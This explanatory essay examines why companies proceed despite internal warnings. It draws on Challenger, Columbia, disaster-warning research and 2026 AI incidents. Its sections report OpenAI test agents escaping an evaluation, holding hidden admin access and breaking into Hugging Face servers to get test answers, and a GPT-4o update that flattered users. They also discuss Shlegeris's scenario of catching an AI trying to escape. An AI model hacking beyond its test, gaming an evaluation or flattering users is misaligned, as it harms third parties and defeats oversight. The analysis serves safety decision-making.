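The promise was a substantial change on paper, because OpenAI had previously used its measures of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a launch. But it applied to launches, so it didn't cover the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in 15 months later. It did call for decisions like the one OpenAI made in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

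### Whether managers should demand numbers

The developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is easy to agree with in hindsight, but a manager who asks for numbers before delaying a release also has good reasons.

Odd behavior is common in new models, and people who look for it may convince themselves they have found it. The AI newsletter Interconnects makes this point about the GPT-4o case and adds that relying on qualitative judgment "feels risky". It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of which looked fine. Other people can't check a tester's unease the way they can check a number. A rule that any tester's unease can stop a launch would give a great deal of power to the most nervous tester, or to one who dislikes the project.

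Outsiders also don't know how often the testers had been wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it has not published how many made testers uneasy and turned out to be harmless. If testers say every new model feels slightly off, OpenAI's decision looks much more reasonable.

A company that acts only on numbers will tend to miss each new kind of problem the first time, because somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can design a test for it. Demanding numbers can also reverse the burden of proof, as it did for the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and had to show that it was unsafe. A number deserves more weight than an impression only if both concern the same behavior, and high scores in math and coding don't show whether a model flatters people.

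A team can often turn an impression into a number within a day. Suppose a tester thinks that a new model flatters users. A colleague collects 40 pairs of replies, each with one from the old model and one from the new, and hides which is which. The tester picks the more flattering reply in each pair. If there were no difference, the tester would pick the new model's reply about 20 times, and would pick it 30 or more times in only about one in 900 such tests. Picking it 30 times would therefore be good evidence that the tester has noticed a real difference, though it would take a further test to show whether the difference is harmful.

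When a qualified person gives a vague warning about a launch, the company should therefore delay briefly and run a quick test. The break-even rule supports this, because postponing an ordinary update by a few days does little harm. Testing first is much riskier with an agent that may be loose on the company's network, since it can do damage while the tester is still comparing replies. In that case the company should stop the agent first and test afterwards.

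### What a credible internal warning contains

A tester who writes only "The new model feels slightly off" leaves the manager to work out what is wrong, how serious it is and what to do about it. This is an invented example of how the same tester could have put it:

> I test the personality of new models before release. The update we plan to ship on Thursday flatters people. When a user describes a bad plan, it praises the plan. I compared 40 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written which, and picked the new model's as the more flattering in 30. Two other testers had noticed the same thing before we discussed it. We don't know how common this will be in real use, and none of our current tests measures it. I'd like us to hold the release until Tuesday while we build a test that does. If the new model does no worse on it than the old one, I'll withdraw my objection.

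The first sentence shows that reporting this kind of problem is the tester's job. The tester admits what they do not know but specifies what the manager should do and until when. The last sentence offers a way to go ahead with the release, so the manager is less likely to mistake the tester for an opponent of it. Although the message is much longer than the original, it leaves the manager with less to find out before acting.

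An effective warning arrives while there is still time to act on it. In the thesis *Internal Audit Effectiveness* (2018), Verbraak-Kolevska found that auditors and managers both considered timing important to whether a warning works. A tester who waits until a report is perfect may deliver it after the launch.

A company could make such messages easier to write by giving staff a form with a space for each of these points. It should still accept incomplete forms, because a tester who has just noticed something may have no comparison or second witness. The manager can help by finding both.

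## Checking before acting, and the delay it causes

A manager who finds a warning credible may still want to check it before stopping anything. According to the National Academies, members of the public also look for confirmation, whatever the hazard, the sender or the channel. UGA College of Public Health's *Don't panic* reports that after Hawaii's false missile alert, most of the residents who answered a survey had looked for more information instead of taking shelter at once.

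Checking first is usually sensible for one person. Many alerts are false, and it takes only a few minutes to turn on the news or call a neighbor. But the people who checked in Hawaii would have lost those minutes if the missile had been real.

Delays add up when several people check a warning in turn. *More than milling* (2022), a case study of students who felt an earthquake in class, points out that emergency responders have to verify an event before they warn anyone, and that those affected often do their own checking in the meantime. A warning inside a company may pass through more people than that. If five people receive it in turn and each spends 40 minutes checking it, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes, and if all five open the same log, the fifth knows hardly more than the first. People who pass on a warning can avoid some of this delay by including what they have already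 checked, what they found and what they haven't looked at yet.

### Messages that leave less to check

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, found that people who received longer warnings on their phones were less inclined to look for and confirm information before acting. The same six researchers had published detailed figures in Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. Volunteers read a warning about an imaginary disaster and rated how they would respond. With the standard 90-character alert, 54% scored above the median for wanting to check first. A 140-character message made no difference, but a 1,380-character message lowered the share to 29%.

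The instructions seem to be the most useful part of a longer message. In another experiment, Bean and colleagues removed one element at a time from a long message. When the message lacked guidance on what to do, 66% of people scored above the median for wanting to check, compared with 46% for the complete message. Removing the sender's name did not make people more likely to want to check.

The length of a warning mattered most when the danger was unfamiliar. With 90-character warnings, 67% of people warned of a radiological hazard scored above the median, compared with 53% for a gunman and 52% for a tsunami. With 1,380 characters, all three were close to 50%. One emergency manager said they would act immediately on a warning about a gunman or a flash flood but would try to verify a radiological one because they understood that hazard less. Few managers have dealt with an AI agent loose on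 their network, so a warning about one probably needs the fuller explanation too.

Even so, the emergency managers in the study preferred 140 characters because they thought people wouldn't read more. The sociologist Dennis Mileti, a co-author of both studies, had argued against this view for years. In a set of slides, Mileti (2009) wrote that keeping things simple works for advertising, but people who have been warned become "information starved" and look elsewhere for whatever the warning leaves out.

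These experiments measured what people said they would do, and a later one had a different result. In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (2018), Sutton, Vos and colleagues showed each of 401 people one of four tsunami warnings. A longer, more specific warning did more than a single 140-character message to help people understand the danger and decide what to do, but it made no significant difference to whether they intended to confirm the warning before acting. The scenario's tsunami was distant, and participants thought they had two to three hours before they needed to act. Fuller messages may matter more when time is short, though nobody has tested this directly.

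During the September 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado, residents whose warnings included a link to more information began avoiding flooded areas after an average of 112 minutes, compared with 298 minutes for those who got no link. But the times varied widely within each group, and people who received links may have differed in other ways. Those who followed a link spent an average of 48 minutes reading. A link to the exact lines of a log would probably save a manager time, while reading a whole transcript could take an afternoon.

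### Leaving the World Trade Center

The evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, shows how people in a workplace responded to real danger. Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, analyzed telephone interviews with survivors. People took longer to start leaving if they looked for more information, obtained more of it, or did more before leaving. People who saw the event as more serious also took longer, perhaps because they had more questions.

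For *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (2011), Gershon, Magda and colleagues surveyed 1,444 people who got out. They asked about activities such as making phone calls, gathering belongings, finishing work and changing shoes. Delaying behaviors and following a group were among the factors associated with evacuation times. Only 20% of respondents had known what to do when the alarm sounded. After the same buildings were bombed in 1993, firefighters found workers still at their desks six hours after the first evacuation order.

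It is hard to know how much of the delay in 2001 was due to checking. Someone who stays in a building longer for any reason has more time to gather information, so some of the checking could be a result of the delay rather than its cause. The interviews were also all with survivors, including the 803 by telephone and 225 face to face in the official investigation, Averill, Mileti and colleagues' *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*. If checking kept some people inside for too long, these studies would understate the harm it did.

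### The smoke-filled room

People also check a warning by watching how others react, which can mislead them if the others are doing the same. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had volunteers fill out questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a wall vent, an experiment described in a textbook from Macmillan. They varied who else was in the room:

| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
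|---|---|
| One volunteer alone | 75% |
| One volunteer and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three volunteers | 38% of groups |

If three volunteers had each decided independently, with a 75% chance of reporting, somebody would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups. But each volunteer could see two people who didn't seem alarmed, and apparently took this as a sign that nothing was wrong. The samples were small, with only ten volunteers sitting with actors and eight groups of three, but the differences are large.

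Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, found a different effect when people couldn't see one another. Each participant overheard what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went to get help within a minute. Of those who believed four others were listening, only 31% had tried to help by the time the seizure ended. Calm faces could not have misled the people in this second group, and the researchers found that they felt less personal responsibility.

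An alert in a company chat channel can go unchecked for two reasons. If forty people see it, each may assume that someone else is handling it. After an hour with no replies, a newcomer may also conclude that the others have judged it harmless, when none of them has opened the log. Assigning one person to each alert addresses the first problem. To address the second, that person could post "I haven't looked at this yet" so that nobody takes the lack of replies to mean the alert is harmless.

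The bystander effect is weaker in some real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of videos of public fights in several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervened and that somebody was more likely to help when more people were present. But a fight is easy to recognize, whereas an unexpected login by an AI agent might be nothing, like smoke from a vent.

### Which checks can change the decision

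At an AI developer, the search for confirmation usually involves some mixture of four steps. Someone tries to make the model repeat the behavior, looks for a fault in the test, asks another team, and puts the matter on the agenda for a meeting. Any of these can be worthwhile or a waste of time:

| Check | It can change the decision if... | It only postpones the decision if... |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behavior | the model would repeat it nearly every time | the behavior is rare, so a clean run proves little |
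| Rule out a broken test | a separate log can show what the agent really did | finding any fault in the test counts as an explanation |
| Ask another team | only that team knows whether the agent had permission | it reads the same transcript and offers an opinion |
| Wait for a meeting | someone there has information or authority that nobody else has | everyone there will hear the same facts a day later |

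Trying to reproduce the behavior is the most tempting of these checks because it feels scientific. Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being real, and a pause is worthwhile above 0.4%, the break-even point in the earlier invented example. Suppose also that if the danger is real, the model misbehaves in one run out of five. One clean run lowers the chance that the alert is real only from 5% to 4%, which is still ten times the break-even point. Getting below that point would take 12 clean runs, or more if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

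Searching for a broken test has a different weakness. Finding one can explain why an agent looked for another way to finish its task, but the agent may still have broken into something.

Before starting a check, the person responsible can write down which results would lead to a pause and which would let the work continue. If the team would do the same thing either way, it should act now and run the check afterwards. Writing this down takes a minute and makes it harder to ask for a second check when the first result is unwelcome.

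### How long to check while the system runs

Even a decisive check takes time, and a real danger can do harm during that time. As before, let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *L* the loss that a pause would avert, and *C* the cost of a pause, assumed fixed for now. Let *t* be the length of the check in hours, and *h* the hourly rate at which a real danger turns into harm. If *h* is constant, the chance that a real danger does its harm during the check is 1 − e⁻ʰᵗ.

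Checking first costs nothing if the alert is false. If it is real, the company still pays for the pause and may also suffer the loss, so the average cost of checking first is:

p × (C + L × (1 − e⁻ʰᵗ))

This is less than *C*, the cost of an immediate pause, as long as:

(1 − p) × C > p × L × (1 − e⁻ʰᵗ)

The left side is what the company saves on average by not pausing for a false alarm. The right side is the average harm done while it checks.

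Suppose, with invented figures, that the alert has a 5% chance of being real, a pause costs $2 million, the possible loss is $500 million and *h* is 1% an hour. The left side is then $1.9 million, and the right side is $25 million multiplied by the chance of harm during the check. That chance has to stay below 7.6%, which it reaches after about 7.9 hours. An immediate pause is therefore worse than a check that takes an afternoon, but better than one that waits for tomorrow's meeting.

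The limit changes a great deal with the other figures. This table keeps the same costs and shows the longest check worth doing while the system runs:

| Chance that the alert is real | Harm comes after 100 hours on average | After 10 hours | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 hours | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 7.9 hours | 47 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 1.6 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

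The more credible a warning is, the less time there is to confirm it before stopping the system. A serious warning deserves a thorough investigation, but with the system stopped. If a warning's credibility is below the break-even point of about 0.4%, checking first is always the better choice, however long it takes.

### Pausing first when restarting is cheap

Treating the cost of a pause as fixed often makes pausing look more expensive than it is. If the alert turns out to be false after an hour, the company can restart the system and lose only an hour's work. Suppose the $2 million was the cost of a 100-hour pause, so that the hourly cost *c* is $20,000, and let *R* be the cost of restarting.

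If the company pauses first and checks second, it loses *c* × *t* while it checks. It also pays *R* for nothing if the alert is false. (If the alert is real, it would have had to stop and restart anyway.) Pausing first is therefore better when:

p × L × (1 − e⁻ʰᵗ) > (1 − p) × R + c × t

If a check takes eight hours and a restart costs $100,000, pausing first costs an extra $255,000 on average, while leaving the system running costs about $1.9 million in expected harm. Pausing first therefore costs less than a seventh as much, whereas the two options were almost equal for an eight-hour check when pausing had a fixed cost of $2 million. Leaving the system running during the check is now the better choice only if the check takes less than about 25 minutes.

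If restarting costs nothing, even those 25 minutes shrink to zero. The company then only has to compare the expected loss from an hour of running, about $250,000 (*p* × *L* × *h*), with the $20,000 cost of an hour's pause. The expected loss is larger, so the company should stop the system before doing any check, however short.

Developers can therefore gain a lot by making work easier to restart, which may only require saving copies of a training run more often. A company can also stop only part of the work, for example by freezing one agent or cutting its network access. Pausing first is harder to justify when thousands of employees or customers depend on the system, because *c* and *R* are then both much larger.

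Stopping the agents may also make the check harder, because some behavior appears only when many of them run together. Saving their logs and memory before shutting them down reduces this problem, and investigators can later run copies in an isolated environment.

### When nobody knows how fast the harm will come

The least reliable of these figures is *h*, because developers have seen few serious incidents and a rate from one model may not apply to the next. But a team can instead calculate how soon the harm would have to come for a particular check to be too slow. With the fixed $2 million pause and a 5% chance that the alert is real, a two-hour check is too slow if a real danger would do its harm within about 25 hours on average. Engineers can discuss whether an agent could do serious damage by tomorrow without agreeing on a rate.

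A middle estimate of *h* can be badly misleading. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 100% an hour, so harm would come after an average of six weeks or one hour. A middle estimate of about 3% an hour gives a 6% chance of harm during a two-hour check, just below the 7.6% limit for keeping the system running. But the true chance is the average of 0.2% and 86%, or about 43%. When the rate is very uncertain, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that it is high, so not knowing *h* is usually a reason to pause.

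The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because an agent that gains access to one system can use it to reach others. In OpenAI's timeline of July 11, an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Three minutes later, Hugging Face's server returned confidential settings, and by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, its credentials were on the agents' message board. OpenAI now gives its teams 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. An agent had built the file at 03:12, so an alert then would have left nearly two hours before the credentials were posted.

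Agents can also act faster than people can read. A post by Dubach, citing Hugging Face's own timeline, puts the campaign at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 163 an hour. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would get through 60 an hour and fall steadily behind. For that reviewer, *t* has no limit while the agents are running, so the formula no longer supports checking first. Three reviewers could just about keep up on average if they worked around the clock and the agents didn't speed up. An automated monitor could read much faster, but someone would still have to decide whether to believe it. If the agents were stopped, ten people reading at the same rate could get through all 17,600 actions in about 29 hours.

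## Why decision-makers proceed after being warned

A manager can receive a warning, believe it, check it and still go ahead. NASA managers did this on the night of January 27, 1986, during a conference call about whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. The call is unusually well documented because many participants later testified about it.

### The night before the Challenger launch

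Each of the shuttle's two boosters was made of steel segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Hot gas leaking through a joint could destroy the vehicle. That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that it would be about 26°F at launch. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight gas got past the first of a joint's two rings and blackened the grease behind it.

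According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Robert Lund, vice president of engineering at the contractor Thiokol, recommended against launching with seals colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy testified that he may have used some of those words. He said he meant that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it.

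NASA asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Someone also pointed out that gas had got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol advised NASA to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

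Half an hour later, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, a more senior official, to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the matter had been settled at his level. The next day a joint leaked, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. But the senior vice president testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion had been much like those before other flights. Both men had taken part in the decision, so they had reason to defend it. Later accounts mostly rely on the commission's evidence, so their agreement with its conclusion adds little support.

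### When engineers have to prove the danger

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters weren't ready, and he said they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

Nobody could have proved that cold seals always fail, because it wasn't true. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held during the launch that killed seven people.

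The break-even rule shows roughly how much the burden of proof matters. In the earlier invented example, a $2 million pause could avert a $500 million loss, so pausing was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 0.4%. A manager who wanted to be 95% sure of the danger before stopping would reject a warning with an even chance of being right, although ignoring it would cost $250 million on average, or 125 times the cost of the pause. The manager would also reject every other warning whose chance of being right was between 0.4% and 95%.

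The burden of proof may have shifted partly because the objection came late. Thiokol had certified the boosters in writing on January 9, so on January 27 its engineers were asking people to overturn an approval, which is harder than withholding one.

Seventeen years later, NASA engineers faced a similar demand with less at stake for the schedule. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to see whether it was damaged. Spaceflight Now recounts three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers wanted evidence of a threat to the flight before they would seek the pictures, which the engineers needed to get that evidence.

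The engineers also requested the photos through their own department instead of through the team running the mission, so managers took the request for a technical wish rather than an urgent need. Some managers asked who wanted the photos before asking whether they were worth having. *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth, and its seven astronauts died. It is uncertain whether anyone could have saved them, but looking at the wing would not have required NASA to cancel anything.

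OpenAI seems to have put the burden of proof on the doubters in the same way on July 7, 2026, when it restarted its hacking tests with a repaired server and no known explanation for the agents' behavior. In the GPT-4o case, too, the testers' unease had to outweigh good test results. As far as is known, nobody openly demanded proof in either case. The burden can fall on doubters without anyone deciding that it should, because the server works again or the test scores are good.

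### How a fault comes to seem normal

The O-rings had worried engineers for years. In a 1977 test, the booster's joints opened under pressure when Thiokol had expected them to close. The commission found that a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" that October. In January 1978 he wrote a memo, which his superior signed, warning that a hot gas leak could cause a catastrophe. They got no reply and sent another memo a year later. The commission found no reply to that one either.

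The joints held once the shuttle began flying, but on its second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring that it was never supposed to touch. NASA did not report this in the senior review before the next flight. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised how much damage they considered acceptable. In July 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of the seals, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

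The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as people gradually redefining something abnormal as normal. In her account, NASA's managers followed the rules, and each decision differed only slightly from the one before. She did not think they had knowingly gambled with lives. If she is right, replacing them with more conscientious managers would not have solved the problem.

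NASA staff also came to describe foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within the range of past experience, and as an accepted risk. The piece that hit *Columbia* came from a part of the fuel tank that was known to have shed foam six times before. Once a fault has a familiar name, someone who raises it again can easily sound uninformed.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, although it can be reasonable to worry less about a fault that has caused no harm. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. The successes were therefore less than 1.3 times as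 likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', although the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

Feynman also objected that damaged seals meant the equipment was not working as designed. He compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, because someone who does not understand why a fault has been harmless so far cannot know when it will cause harm.

AI developers see enough misbehavior that they can get used to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems in tests before release. An engineer who hears this might conclude that the problem is serious across the industry, or that such incidents are a normal part of testing.

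Normalization would explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on June 27, but they may have misjudged one unfamiliar case. Their decision would look much more like what happened with the O-rings if they had already closed several similar alerts, each slightly worse than the last.

### Near misses counted as successes

Normalization takes many repetitions, but a single near miss can also mislead people. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Raters judged the manager about as favorably after a near miss as after a success, and much more favorably after either than after a failure.

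In a second set of experiments, participants made decisions about a simulated space mission. All participants saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only some an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those participants felt safer and more often chose the riskier option.

Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escape a flood undamaged become more likely to let their flood insurance lapse. But these policyholders might be saving money for other reasons, and the space-mission studies asked people about imaginary situations. Neither the field data nor the studies establish how strong the effect would be in a company where someone could lose a job over the decision.

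The shuttle program had several near misses that could have served as warnings:

| When | What went wrong | Why it was not a disaster | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas burned an O-ring | The burn was too shallow to break the seal | Left it out of the next senior launch review |
| December 1988 | Debris knocked a tile off *Atlantis* | A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under that tile | Changed the material that had come loose and closed the matter |
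| October 2002 | Foam gouged a booster | It did not hit the orbiter, where the crew was | Launched two more shuttles before closing the matter, the second of them *Columbia* |

The 1988 case shows that NASA could take a near miss seriously, since it had the crew inspect the damage during the flight with a camera on a robotic arm. *Columbia* had no arm in 2003, but managers turned down the chance to get pictures from elsewhere.

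A near miss should often make people more worried. Suppose a test environment has two barriers between an AI agent and the internet. Its designers think each barrier fails independently in 1 of every 100 tests, so an agent should escape in 1 of every 10,000. In the first 20 tests, the first barrier fails four times and the second always holds. The first barrier now seems to fail about one time in five, which raises the estimated chance of an escape to 1 in 500, 20 times the original estimate. A manager who counts only escapes would see 20 successful tests and miss this increase in risk.

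In a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, people took more risk if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to protect themselves if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

OpenAI's response on July 5 can be described in two ways. Responders quickly replaced a compromised server, which sounds like a success. They also discovered that agents had held administrator access to it unnoticed for nine days. Restarting the tests is easier after hearing the first description. OpenAI has not published how its staff described the incident to the people who approved the restart.

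### What a pause seems to cost

Even a manager who sees the danger clearly may think stopping isn't worth the delay. Mulloy's remark about April was about the schedule, and so was the executives' answer to the two OpenAI employees who emailed them about monitoring. A missed date is a definite loss that everyone will notice, while the benefit of a pause is usually an accident that does not happen, so nobody gets credit for it.

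Money already spent can add to the pressure to proceed. Suppose a company has spent $90 million of a $100 million training budget when a warning arrives. A week's pause costs about what it would have cost on the first day, since training can resume from a saved copy. The $90 million is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover, so it should not affect the choice. But a manager is likely to think about it anyway, and may have to explain it to the board.

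A fault can become more expensive to correct each time decision-makers choose to proceed. In September 1977, when NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle boosters wanted to change the joint, some of the casings had not yet had their final machining. By 1986, the same change would have interrupted a working shuttle program.

Competitors make pausing look even less attractive. On July 28, 2026, staff of several rival developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, saying the United States can't pause because China won't.

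A rival can raise the break-even point in two ways. The company that pauses may lose customers, which raises the cost of pausing. The pause may also prevent less harm, because the rival could cause some of it anyway. Suppose competition raises the cost from $2 million to $20 million, and half of the $500 million loss would happen even if the company paused. The break-even point then rises from 0.4% to 8%.

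Competition is a much stronger argument against some pauses than others. A company that stops developing more capable models for a year might well find that a competitor has built them instead. But if the company's own agents are loose on its network, no competitor will cause that damage in its place, and switching off a test for three days gives competitors very little advantage. Managers who cite the race should be able to say what a rival would gain from the proposed pause.

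### Employees and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic

The disagreement over what a pause is worth has continued since the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

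OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and pointed to a recent delay in training a model. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model, supports that point.

These accounts are good evidence of distrust but weaker evidence of what executives do. The sources are anonymous, it is unclear what share of the staff agrees with them, and they describe fears about future decisions rather than decisions already made. The distrust dates back to at least June 2024, when a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly complained of recklessness and secrecy at the company, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points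 to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The division is also not simply between researchers and managers. Pachocki, who is both an executive and a scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought the company was trying its best.

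The leaders of both companies therefore seem to accept much of the warning. In terms of the six stages, they have received, understood and believed it, and the argument is now about what to do. More evidence may not change their minds if they already believe in the danger and think that stopping alone would achieve little.

### Whether catching an AI escaping would be enough

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a similar argument two years earlier in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He imagined a developer whose AI systems could do almost all intellectual work and were already doing much of the company's research. He doubted that catching a model trying to escape would end the company's debate over whether to slow down or undeploy, although many people assume it would.

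In his scenario, worried staff want to shut the model down. Skeptics reply that models do strange things all the time and that one attempt does not prove a lasting intention to escape. They add that competitors are close behind, that the government is worried about China, and that a shutdown would take away most of the company's research capacity. Each of these arguments might persuade a reasonable executive, so the developer could patch the hole and carry on.

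OpenAI came close to testing this in July 2026. It patched a hole on July 5 and carried on, much as Shlegeris had predicted. After July 19 it went further, deactivating and encrypting the research model and restricting researchers' access to it. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that OpenAI did this despite a possible stock market listing and growing competition.

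This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Shlegeris, but the evidence that finally led OpenAI to act was far stronger than an attempted escape. Its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its own role secret for long. The model OpenAI locked away also had no customers, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, stayed in use.

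The July incident also differed from the scenario because the agents were mostly trying to get answers to a test. An executive could treat that as a problem with the test, which is easier to fix than a model that tries to escape. The comparison therefore does not refute Shlegeris's main point. A developer that stops after a public break-in may still continue after a private discovery, especially if it depends on the model for its own work.

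### The warnings nobody remembers

All of these cases look worse because they ended badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge several decisions, including a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the doctor's decision more highly if they read that the patient had survived than if they read that he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

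Before an accident, the same bias works in the other direction. NASA's earlier decisions to fly with damaged seals looked sound because those crews came home. Judging the *Challenger* managers more harshly than the managers who approved those flights is justified only if the *Challenger* managers knew something on January 27 that wasn't known before. They did, because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch and the contractor's engineers had opposed flying. The officials who told the commission that they would have stopped the launch if they had known are less convincing, because they said so after learning the outcome.

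Most histories also omit warnings about dangers that never materialized. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, gave NASA three reasons to delay *Challenger*: the cold seals, the rough seas and the ice on the launch pad. Another contractor was also worried about the ice. Of the three, only the seals caused the shuttle's destruction, but a manager hearing all three that night could not easily have known which one to believe.

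Whether ignoring a warning was unreasonable depends partly on how many equally serious warnings the company gets for each disaster. With the same break-even point of 0.4%, a company that gets 100 should have stopped, because the chance of disaster per warning is 1%. For a company that gets 1,000, the chance is only 0.1%, and it needs a better way to sort its warnings. An outsider who sees only the disaster can't tell which situation the company was in.

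Some problems also appear only in use. As Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi said in February 2023, the month the company introduced its Bing chatbot, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." That is a fair defense of releasing a chatbot that may give odd answers, provided the company can withdraw it quickly, but a poor one of running agents that can break into other people's computers, because the people who bear the risk have not agreed to take part in the test.

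However, the drawbacks of delay can't fully explain the decision to launch. NASA had already called off a launch on the afternoon of January 27 because of high crosswinds. The seals had no temperature limit of their own, so that evening the engineers had to argue for one.

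## Thresholds that say when work must stop

NASA postponed *Challenger*'s launch when crosswinds exceeded a limit it had already set, so nobody had to prove that the wind would cause an accident. A threshold is a condition, set in advance, that calls for a specific response. People can agree on one before they know whose schedule it will disrupt.

To work under pressure, a threshold needs a condition that people can observe, a schedule for checking it, a named response, and protection against anyone redefining it on the day. "We will stop if a model becomes dangerous" has none of these. This invented rule has all four:

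> If an agent in a test connects to any machine not on the test's written list, the on-call engineer stops every run of that test within 15 minutes. The monitor checks connections continuously. Nobody may change the list or this rule while the test is running.

This rule would have required OpenAI's responders to stop the evaluation on June 27, because the evaluation's agents were reaching the rest of the network. Such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, but it is fairly obvious that agents should be prohibited from leaving their test.

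NASA's 1985 launch restriction on the shuttle's seals lacked the last requirement, since Mulloy could keep waiving it.

### What a model can do and what it has done

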